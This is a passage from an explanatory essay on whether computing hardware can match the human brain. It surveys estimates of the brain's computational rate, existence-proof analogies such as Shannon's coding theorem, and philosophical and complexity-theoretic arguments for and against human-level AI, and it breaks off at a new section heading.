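# Can computers match the human brain as Moore's law slows? What the brain's existence proves and what remains to be designed

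## Brain-equivalent computing and Moore's law: the basic terms

Brain-equivalent computing means computing by a machine that equals the human brain. The usual argument that such a machine is coming, and roughly when, is that brains exist and consist of ordinary matter, and computers improve at a rate one can plot, so at some point on the plot a computer will equal a brain. In a classic version, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (one MIPS is a million computer instructions per second). He extended a curve of computing power per dollar and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

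Spelled out, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. Some physical system can do what human minds do. The brain settles this.
2. A digital computer can do it too. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, grants this without defending it, and lists Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose among the doubters.
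3. The brain's work comes to some number of operations per second, and people can estimate that number well enough to mark it on a graph. Published estimates differ by a factor of a billion or more.
4. Hardware goes on improving until it reaches that number, at a price somebody will pay.
5. Somebody finds the software. A machine with ample power and no suitable program does nothing that a brain does.

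The argument can fail at any point after the first. The brain is an existence proof, which shows that a thing of this kind exists but not necessarily how to find or make another. A constructive proof, or a design in engineering, gives the procedure for doing so.

### Equal speed, equal efficiency, equal ability

A machine could be called equal to the brain in at least three senses. It has equal speed if it performs as many relevant operations per second as the brain does, by some estimate of the brain's rate. It has equal efficiency if it does this using about as much power as the brain, roughly 20 watts. It has equal ability if it performs the cognitive tasks that people perform, however it works internally.

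Frontier, an American supercomputer, shows how far these can come apart. According to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, it performs 1.685 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second (additions, multiplications and the like) and draws 21 megawatts. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ such operations per second are enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. If so, Frontier has about 1,700 times the speed it needs. It also draws about a million times the brain's power, and even per operation it uses some 600 times as much energy as a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts. So it has the speed without the efficiency. (On the higher estimates of the brain it lacks the speed as well.)

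Frontier's abilities depend on the program it is running. A supercomputer running a weather model can predict the weather but cannot do an unrelated task such as ordering lunch. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* makes a similar comparison and adds that the world's largest supercomputer does not yet approximate human intelligence. That judgment applies to the programs available at the time of writing, and the same machine can run better ones later.

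A computer can also match a human ability without matching the brain's speed. Sandberg (2016) points out in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer does it quickly in memory. An ordinary processor therefore beats people at sorting with a minute fraction of the brain's estimated speed, because human thought uses an enormous amount of neural activity for each small conscious step. Other mental tasks may not allow such a large reduction in computation.

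Carlsmith treats a cognitive task as a relationship between inputs and outputs. For example, a task might be to read a description of a complex software problem and produce working code within an hour, or to read a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and produce a competent review within a week. The definition does not cover consciousness or moral standing, so equal ability at such tasks would not settle whether a machine is conscious or has moral standing.

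Carlsmith uses an analogy to show why the phrase "the computing power equivalent to the brain" is unclear. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river, and the only bridge you know of is steel. You can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the job of that steel, but a better design might need only half as many. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "really" equivalent to has no useful answer until you say what you want the number for. Similarly, most estimates for the brain aim at an amount of computing that would suffice, and the true minimum could be a good deal lower.

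A computer does not have to work like the brain to match its abilities, but some designs do imitate how the brain works. A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. A neuromorphic chip imitates the brain less closely, using circuits that mimic neurons and synapses and keep memory next to computation.

### The brain in a few figures

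A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It has a cell body, branching dendrites that mostly receive, and a long axon that sends. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge rushes in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon.

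A synapse is the junction where the axon of one neuron meets another cell, usually at a dendrite, across a very thin gap. An arriving spike can release chemicals into the gap. These bind to receptors on the other side and slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and much of learning appears to consist of these changes in weights.

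The standard count for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, of which *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, places 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to a 2009 study of only four men's brains. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second group applied the same method to the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference, but it hardly matters for comparing brains with computers, because the other unknowns are much larger than the gap between 61 and 99 billion.

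Each neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. The brain uses about 20 watts (Wang, 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*), though some authors give 10 or 12.

How often neurons fire is harder to estimate, and it matters more. An average near one spike per second is a fair round figure, though it could be several times too high or too low. Single neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, and many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average of that order, but the brain's energy supply seems to rule that out. Carlsmith cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 per second. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*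 cites rodent studies with higher means, from 1.5 to 4 per second, though recording methods may favour the most active cells.

Multiplying Carlsmith's firing rates by the number of synapses gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second. Researchers disagree about how much computation to count for each arrival.

### Moore's law and the units of computing

Moore's law is the observed doubling, about every two years, of the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip. It describes a pace that the industry kept up for decades, not a law of nature. It does not directly measure speed, price or energy use.

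People often use "Moore's law" to mean something broader than growth in transistor counts. Moravec's curve, for instance, shows how much computation $1,000 buys, and it starts in 1900 with mechanical calculators, long before transistors existed. By his figures, the capacity of computers doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. A trend of this kind could continue after growth in transistor counts slows, or end even if that growth stays steady.

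Dennard scaling, a less famous companion of Moore's law, was the rule that smaller transistors need proportionally less power, so that power per unit of chip area stays constant. While it held, each generation of chips could run faster without running hotter. Moore's law continued after Dennard scaling broke down, but without one of its main benefits. Aimone (2017), in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, noted that over about a decade the smallest features on chips had shrunk from roughly 65 nanometres to under 10, while common processors stayed at about 4 gigahertz because of heat.

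Amounts of computation are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations performed per second, so the two units differ in the same way as litres and litres per second. In Carlsmith's example, ResNet-152, a program that recognises images, takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image. Training it, which meant adjusting its internal numbers on examples until it worked, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more. A single graphics chip of 2020 with a speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could in principle classify the image in a ten-thousandth of a second and do the training in a little over a day. Even a good estimate of the brain's speed covers only what it takes to *run* something brain-like, not the total computation needed to train it or to search for a design in the first place.

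FLOP/s also don't measure memory capacity or how fast data can move, and a shortage of either can stall a computer that does arithmetic quickly. Carlsmith reports that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store all the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

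Nearly all the figures in this subject are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Ten doublings make a factor of about a thousand, or three orders of magnitude, so a quantity that doubles every two years grows by one order of magnitude every six to seven years. The range Carlsmith finds plausible for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans four orders of magnitude. Two forecasters who start from opposite ends of this range and agree on everything else, including a two-year doubling, will predict dates about 27 years apart.

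The Landauer limit is the minimum energy that erasing one bit of information must release as heat. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature.

### Who claims what

Those who extrapolate from hardware trends hold that, as Moravec (1998) writes in *Power and Presence*, "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing ..." In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil multiplies the brain's 100 trillion connections by 200 computations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ computations per second, and then asks when machines will catch up. Carlsmith notes that both acknowledge the problem of software and offer further arguments for expecting it to be solved.

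A second group argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers who can plan ahead should manage it in the not-too-distant future. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, object that this overlooks an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only worlds containing observers get observed. We would find that intelligence had evolved on our planet however unlikely that was. They then explore how much of the argument still holds. Repeating evolution's work by brute force looks remote either way, because they estimate that matching its computing power would take more than a century of Moore's law, as *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports.

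Sceptics disagree about what the obstacle is, and some say it is physics and cost. Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, against the brain's 10 watts. Closing that gap would take about 40 doublings, or 120 years at three years each. He saw no other impediment in principle. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* also argues that energy use makes a machine far beyond human ability highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, though not impossible in principle. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers goes further in a December 2025 essay, as summarised in OODA Loop's *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the breadth of human ability, may never emerge, because the idea ignores the physical limits of computation.

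Others think the hardware is already nearly good enough and that people still lack the design, specifically knowledge of the algorithms. In a discussion of *Brain efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author estimates that about 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network at around a kilowatt each. By the author's reckoning, that is a hundred times less efficient than the brain but still cheap compared with a human salary.

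Two estimates of the power needed to run one human-level mind, a kilowatt and 10 terawatts, differ by ten orders of magnitude. Improvements in chips between the two estimates can explain only a small part of the difference. Krauss did not say what model of the brain he had in mind. Sandberg worked backwards from the 10 terawatts and the average energy used per operation by the world's computers, and arrived at about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is higher than most estimates for the brain.

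## What the brain's existence proves about building one

People can know that something exists and still be decades away from making it. The theory of error-correcting codes has an unusually clear example, because nobody disputes the dates of the existence proof and the later constructions.

### Shannon's codes

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out how fast anyone can send information over a line that corrupts some of it. Take a line that flips each bit (a 0 or a 1) with probability p. To guard against this, the sender replaces each message with a longer string, its codeword, which the receiver has a chance of recognising even after some flips. The rate R is the number of message bits per bit sent. Shannon proved that every such line has a capacity C, which in this case is

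C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the line flips 11% of the bits, its capacity C is almost exactly one half. Codes can make the chance of a misread message as small as you like at any rate below C, but not at rates above it.

Shannon proved this without constructing a good code. He calculated how well a codebook of random strings does on average. The line flips about pn of the n bits in a block, so the received string is one of roughly 2^(nH(p)) strings surrounding the codeword sent. The receiver can decode it wrongly if another codeword is just as close to it. For any one random codeword, the chance of that is about 2^(nH(p)) / 2^n, which equals 2^(−nC). There are about 2^(nR) codewords, so the expected number of false matches is about 2^(−n(C−R)), which shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer if R is below C. The average codebook is therefore good, and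 at least one codebook must be as good as the average.

The argument proves that good codebooks exist and also that most random ones are good, since their average error is tiny. You could therefore make a good one by tossing coins. But with blocks of 1,000 bits and a rate of 0.4, the codebook has 2⁴⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹²⁰. Because they follow no pattern, the receiver would have to search the whole list for the entry closest to what arrived, and no memory could hold that list. After 1948 engineers still needed a code that performed almost as well as a random one but had enough structure to decode with little computation.

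Coding theorists found many codes with structure. Richard Hamming published a family in 1950 that corrects single errors, and Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published one in 1960 that later protected the data on compact discs. These codes were useful but fell well short of capacity at practical lengths. In the early 1960s Robert Gallager, at MIT, invented low-density parity-check codes, which came with a workable decoding method and can get very close to capacity. But the computers of the time could not run the decoder at useful lengths, and researchers mostly ignored the codes for about thirty years.

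In 1993, Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, the first practical codes to come near the limit. Two simple encoders process the same message, one of them in shuffled order, and two decoders then pass their guesses back and forth, each using the other's to improve its own. In simulations these codes needed only about 17% more signal power than the theoretical minimum, but their inventors had no proof that the method would reach capacity. In 2009, Erdal Arıkan published polar codes, with an explicit recipe for constructing them, a fast decoder and a proof that they reach capacity on a broad class of lines.

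It took 45 years to get from the existence proof to a practical near-match, and 61 to get to an explicit construction with a proof. Shannon's theorem gave engineers good reason to keep looking and a target to measure their work against, but no way to predict how long the search would take. Gallager's codes give some support to people who forecast from hardware, because the design was good and one of the things missing for thirty years was a computer fast enough to run it.

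### Birds, the sun and brains

People who argue about artificial minds cite precedents from nature, such as bird flight. Birds show that something heavier than air can fly, but inventors who copied the flapping wing mostly failed. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust. Around 1799 George Cayley separated the two, using a fixed surface for lift and another device for thrust, and the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft follows that division. Copying the bird turned out to be harder. In 2010 the Snowbird, a Canadian machine generally credited with the first sustained human-powered flight by flapping, stayed up for about 20 seconds.

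The brain is a limited precedent for computers, as birds were for flying machines. No living bird that flies weighs much more than 20 kilograms, so birds didn't show that a flying machine could carry a person. The brain proves that its levels of ability and efficiency can occur together in living tissue. It leaves open whether silicon can match either, and whether anything can do better.

The sun is the discouraging precedent, because people have known for decades how it produces energy, but no fusion plant yet supplies electricity commercially. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that the sun runs on the fusion of hydrogen into helium, and by 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out the main reactions. People set off fusion in a bomb in 1952. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet using 2.05 megajoules of laser light,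 but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid.

Part of the reason is that nobody can copy the way the sun produces fusion. The sun's own weight holds its fuel together, and the fuel burns so slowly that a cubic metre of the core gives off only a few hundred watts, about as much as a compost heap. A reactor of practical size has to burn its fuel far faster, which requires heating it to around ten times the temperature of the sun's centre.

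On this point the brain seems closer to the bird. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, works at body temperature, and doesn't depend on enormous size or any condition that engineers could not reproduce. Humans also produce about four new ones per second. The best answer to a sceptic who calls the brain a bare existence proof, like Shannon's theorem, is that a physical procedure constructs every brain. A genome directs the growth of an embryo, and the resulting child learns for years from other people and from the world. This procedure runs reliably in ordinary matter, and the genome it starts from has only about three billion letters from an alphabet of four, or around 750 megabytes.

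But nobody knows how to run that procedure on anything except cells. The 750 megabytes are instructions for a living cell, and they do nothing without the chemistry that carries them out. We also don't know which parts of the procedure matter for intelligence and which are there because an animal has to digest food and fight infections. Evolution arrived at the genome only after a very long search. The reply therefore shifts the dispute from what is possible to how much of the procedure people have to understand and how much work it would take to find a substitute for the rest.

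An artificial substitute for the brain could use more or less energy than the brain does. Sandberg, in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, calls the energy use of the brain's computation "merely a proof of existence" that such efficient systems are possible. He points out that biology works under constraints an engineer can ignore. An organism has to build itself from the inside, out of cells with a particular metabolism, to solve the problems of a particular environment. An artificial network can also use operations that a brain apparently cannot perform directly, such as inverting a large matrix, because each neuron receives only local signals. He expects artificial minds designed from scratch to work differently from ours, and thinks copying the brain makes sense mainly if nobody can find another way, or if people want the particular properties of existing brains.

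### Chalmers's two arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the inference from brains to machines a careful form in 2010, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He offered two separate routes. By "AI" he meant artificial intelligence of at least human level, and by "before long" he meant something like within centuries. The argument from evolution, slightly reworded, is:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
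2. If evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The argument from emulation is:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long we will be able to emulate that machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Defeaters are things that would stop people from using an ability they would otherwise have, such as a disaster that ends research or a decision not to build such machines.

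In both arguments, the brain's existence supports only the first premise, and whether the argument succeeds depends almost entirely on the second. Without the words "before long", the second premise of the evolution argument is quite plausible, because a physical procedure has already produced a brain, so some physical procedure can. But "before long" makes the premise a forecast of how fast people will learn something, and the examples of the bird and the sun don't show whether that forecast is right. Evolution's success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because of the observation selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe.

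The emulation argument avoids that problem because it starts from the finished brain, so it doesn't depend on how likely the brain was to evolve. But it assumes that people will be able to measure a brain in enough detail and turn the measurements into a working model. Chalmers's generous reading of "before long" makes this assumption easier to accept, but it also makes the argument nearly useless for predicting a particular decade.

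### Are brains too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, deny that anyone will ever emulate a brain. They also think that no other route to human-level AI is open, so if they are right, the brain's existence tells engineers nothing useful. The computer scientist William Rapaport, whose institution, the University at Buffalo, is also Smith's, lays out their reasoning and replies to it. As Rapaport (2023) reconstructs it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the core of the argument is this:

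1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which takes a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in a way that predicts them.
4. So it is impossible to engineer human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. They say that complex systems are non-ergodic, so averaging over space and time loses information about them, and non-Markovian, so what they do next depends on more than the last step or two. Statistical models usually assume that a system lacks one or both of these properties. Landgrebe and Smith say that turbulence is one of the simplest complex systems, yet nobody can compute its flows. Even an approximate model must fail, they say, because its results drift away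 from reality exponentially fast. They compare hoping for a human-level machine to hoping for a perpetual motion machine.

Rapaport thinks that they switch between two meanings of "cannot": that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and that there could never be one. Their conclusion depends on the stronger claim, but their evidence supports only the weaker one. They often concede this in their wording, writing of "existing" mathematics and "known" types of model. Yet they say explicitly that they mean impossibility for a priori mathematical reasons, and they give the halting problem as their example. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He did so by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and they offer no comparable proof. They grant that mathematicians will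 discover new kinds of models, but reply that modelling complex systems would take a bigger revolution than the invention of calculus, and that leading figures, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled one out. As Rapaport says, this is an appeal to authority.

He also rejects the claim that emulation is the only way. In his usage, one system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same internal steps. Most AI researchers want at most a simulation, and it doesn't need to match any particular person, only to fall somewhere within the range of human abilities. The argument about modelling brains doesn't bear on whether a machine can equal human ability unless intelligence requires brain-like internals, as Landgrebe and Smith assume it does.

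The point about exponential drift is the closest they come to a mathematical argument. Rapaport reads it as a hint that complete models are computationally intractable, and replies that some cases of an intractable problem can still be easy, but the point deserves a more direct answer. Small errors in a weather model grow until, after a couple of weeks, its forecast no longer matches the real weather. Yet the model still produces believable weather, with fronts and storms in sensible places. A model of a brain might drift in the same way and soon think different thoughts from the original. That would be a serious failure if you wanted to predict what one person will do next month, but it would matter much less if you wanted something that thinks about as well as a person, because a real person's thoughts would also drift if their morning had gone slightly differently.

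Rapaport's last reply is that people manage without perfect models. Landgrebe and Smith say that a self-driving car needs the reliability of mathematical proof. Human drivers have no such reliability, so the sensible comparison is whether the car has fewer serious accidents than they do. More generally, any creature that thinks has to leave most of the world out of its picture of the world, or it would never act. People are finite systems with partial knowledge, yet they cope with a complex world. Their existence shows that any argument that such systems cannot cope is wrong somewhere.

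Chatbots have also weakened one of their specific claims, that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation, taken as a whole. Chatbots trained on text now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though they make mistakes. Given those mistakes, the claim could still be literally true, but only if "appropriately" means a standard that people don't always meet either.

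Landgrebe and Smith may be right that a predictive model of a whole brain is far beyond present methods, and that should lower confidence in emulation. But the difficulty doesn't make emulation impossible, and it has little bearing on other approaches.

### Is learning human behaviour intractable?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that the mind is a kind of computation, and therefore that a program with human abilities can exist. But it claims to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

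The proof comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size n. For n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs only 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Nobody has found a tractable method for the large class of problems called NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe none exists.

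The authors imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Situations are strings of n bits and behaviours are strings of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

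Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The term |Bₛ|/|B| is the score she would get by guessing. If a person might show two of eight possible behaviours, it is 25%. She has to beat this by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Her method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n), which may also shrink within the same kind of limit.

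To show that this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. You can sample pairs (x, y) from a distribution, where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. You know that either a fast program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to work out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though they are almost as different as they could be.

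The reduction then runs as follows. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method M.

1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its samples to M, treating each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour", with K set equal to k.
2. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples.
3. Repeat many times (but still a tractable number) and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

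If a perfect predictor exists, M must find a program that does better than chance in a fair share of its runs, so repeated runs will almost certainly find one. If no perfect predictor exists, no program of the allowed size can do well, so M cannot return one that does. Running M repeatedly would therefore show, with high probability, whether a perfect predictor exists. That would be a fast solution to a problem that has none, so M cannot exist. This result is called the Ingenia Theorem.

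They give Dr. Ingenia favourable conditions. Her data contain no errors or sampling bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and the difficulty lies in finding it, even if every candidate program runs quickly. Because real engineers work under worse conditions, they argue, the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one substantial capacity such as language or reasoning, and that present systems are "decoys". Building the capacities one at a time wouldn't help, they argue, because a tractable way to build and join the parts would also be a tractable way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

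The theorem is about finding a program that produces human-like behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that such a program exists and may run quickly, so a brain that runs one is not a counterexample. This only partly answers the objection that, since brains exist, something must have produced human-like behaviour in a finite time. A defender could add that evolution kept whatever survived, and the result became human behaviour, so evolution never had to match a distribution of behaviour set in advance.

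Children show that a learner with a suitable starting point can learn human behaviour. A child inherits a brain already suited to learning from other people, hears them talk and sees what they do in various situations, and within several years behaves much as they do. This is close to Dr. Ingenia's task, but with far worse data than hers. A single success can't contradict a theorem about what happens as n grows without limit, but this one means that the theorem must be about learning something more general than human behaviour.

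*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies where this happens in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with D as the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in their reduction D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. D has to be this general because the reduction must work on every instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, and nobody has shown that those instances resemble human behaviour. A method could therefore learn well from human examples and fail on the strange distributions in the reduction, without contradicting anything van Rooij and colleagues have proved. If D really is arbitrary, the theorem amounts to the claim that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

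Guerzhoy supports this by showing that the same proof would rule out things people have already done. Every step still holds if "human-like AI" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs more than a decade ago. He adds that the proof would also make it intractable to learn a trivial task, telling images of below-average brightness from brighter ones (the cut-off is 128 on a scale from 0 to 255).

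He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its general type are NP-hard. Many puzzles of that type are easy, so you have to examine the particular one. Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess, which excludes an enormous number of possible distributions before any learning starts. The claim of a lower bound fails for the same reason. Dr. Ingenia's perfect data makes her task easier than the real one, but she may also face any distribution, which could make it much harder.

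This objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he allows that somebody might repair the proof. To do so, they would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency built into any learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, the kind that first did well on ImageNet, have a bias that suits natural images. A repaired proof would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour well enough, and the bias children inherit is evidence against that claim.

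He also considers a cleverer repair. People can follow algorithms, so human behaviour may contain some unlearnable functions, such as the output of a cryptographic code. But people mostly work such things out with pen and paper, and the learning problem may become easy if the data include the written steps. Without those steps, the problem is hard for an uninteresting reason, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key you have never seen. Anyone attempting this kind of repair would have to show that somebody cares about the unlearnable part of human behaviour.

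There is a simpler reason to doubt the conclusions drawn from the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AIs fail even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, which is to do slightly better than chance. Taken literally, this is hard to believe. Almost none of the possible strings of a hundred letters are ones a person would write, yet chatbots nearly always produce strings that a person might write. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that the standard has to hold as situations become longer and more complex without limit. But then it is unclear what follows for situations of the size that people actually deal with, which are the only ones a machine has to handle to match human ability.

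The debate has changed little since. In their 2026 article *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the result as established and write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces a human-level AI. They don't mention Guerzhoy's criticism. In a footnote, they allow that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on clearly bounded tasks, and claim impossibility only for performance across all domains. That position is more modest, but it still rests on the proof in which D can be anything.

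## How much computation the human brain performs

Nobody can count a brain's operations the way an engineer counts a chip's, because people don't agree on what one operation is. It could be a spike arriving at a synapse, a neuron firing, or a single protein changing shape. The answer also depends on what you want the brain to do. Moravec estimates that a person working through a program by hand performs less than one instruction per second, but that a computer would need 10¹⁴ instructions per second to imitate the same person.

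The same problem arises in counting a machine's computation. A pocket calculator that adds two numbers performs one addition. Simulating the voltage in each of its transistors to reproduce that addition might take millions of operations, and simulating all its atoms would be too much for any computer on Earth. But replacing the calculator only requires doing the addition.

An emulator of a computer chip can ignore small changes in voltage, because the chip's logic depends only on whether each voltage counts as a 0 or a 1. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this scale separation in their 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A model of a turbulent fluid can't ignore small swirls, because they can change large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain is more like the chip, so a simple rule for each synapse, for instance, might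 replace the detailed chemistry inside it. Nobody has shown at what scale this works in a brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if it works at no scale, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

Better data alone may not settle how much computation the brain performs. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the standard methods of neuroscience to study a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor that engineers understand completely. Carlsmith reports that they found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information, even though they could observe and change anything in it. The physicist David Wolpert told Carlsmith that people are basically clueless about how the brain's computation works, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020).

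Experts' answers depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Carlsmith found that some experts start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that it leaves out something important. Others start with the brain's full biological complexity and ask for evidence that a model can leave any of it out. Neither kind of evidence exists for most of the brain, so both groups can reasonably keep their initial views.

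*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises Carlsmith's longer report. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, working from physical limits, and comparing communication in brains and computers.

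### Counting spikes and synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to the method that models mechanisms. He reasons that whatever happens inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The basic sum is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse.

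With low values for all three, this gives

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s,

and with high values

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The simplest model needs one FLOP per arriving spike, to add the synaptic weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. The higher figure of 100 FLOPs allows for complications, such as a synapse whose effect depends on how recently it was active.

The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, so 10¹¹ neurons again need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of that range is enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how channels in the membrane open and close as the voltage changes, if the model uses a single voltage for the whole neuron. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider even this more detailed than necessary.

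Carlsmith is less sure about learning, but thinks it plausibly fits in the same range, partly because some of the changes involved happen slowly and a computer wouldn't have to update them often. The brain's other signals include chemicals that spread widely through it, electric fields, direct electrical links between cells, and whatever its non-neuronal cells contribute. He argues that modelling these would add little to the total because they are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes, though he doesn't claim they are unimportant.

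At least nine earlier estimates also multiply the number of synapses by the firing rate, and they range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Carlsmith points out, none of them is a good guide if the basic approach is wrong. They differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they assume, and many use rates that now look too high. Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶, for example, would fall to 10¹⁴ at one spike per second and one calculation per spike.

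Estimates also differ greatly depending on how a program treats idle synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom give 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, assuming that the computer updates each of 10¹⁵ synapses 1,000 times per second at ten FLOP per update. (Those figures actually multiply to 10¹⁹, an inconsistency that Carlsmith noticed.) If the computer updated each synapse only when a spike arrived, at one spike per second, it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A program can often skip an idle synapse and calculate what has changed when the next spike arrives. Much of the 1,000-fold difference in update rates may therefore reflect how people write simulations rather than what the brain does.

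### How complicated is a single neuron?

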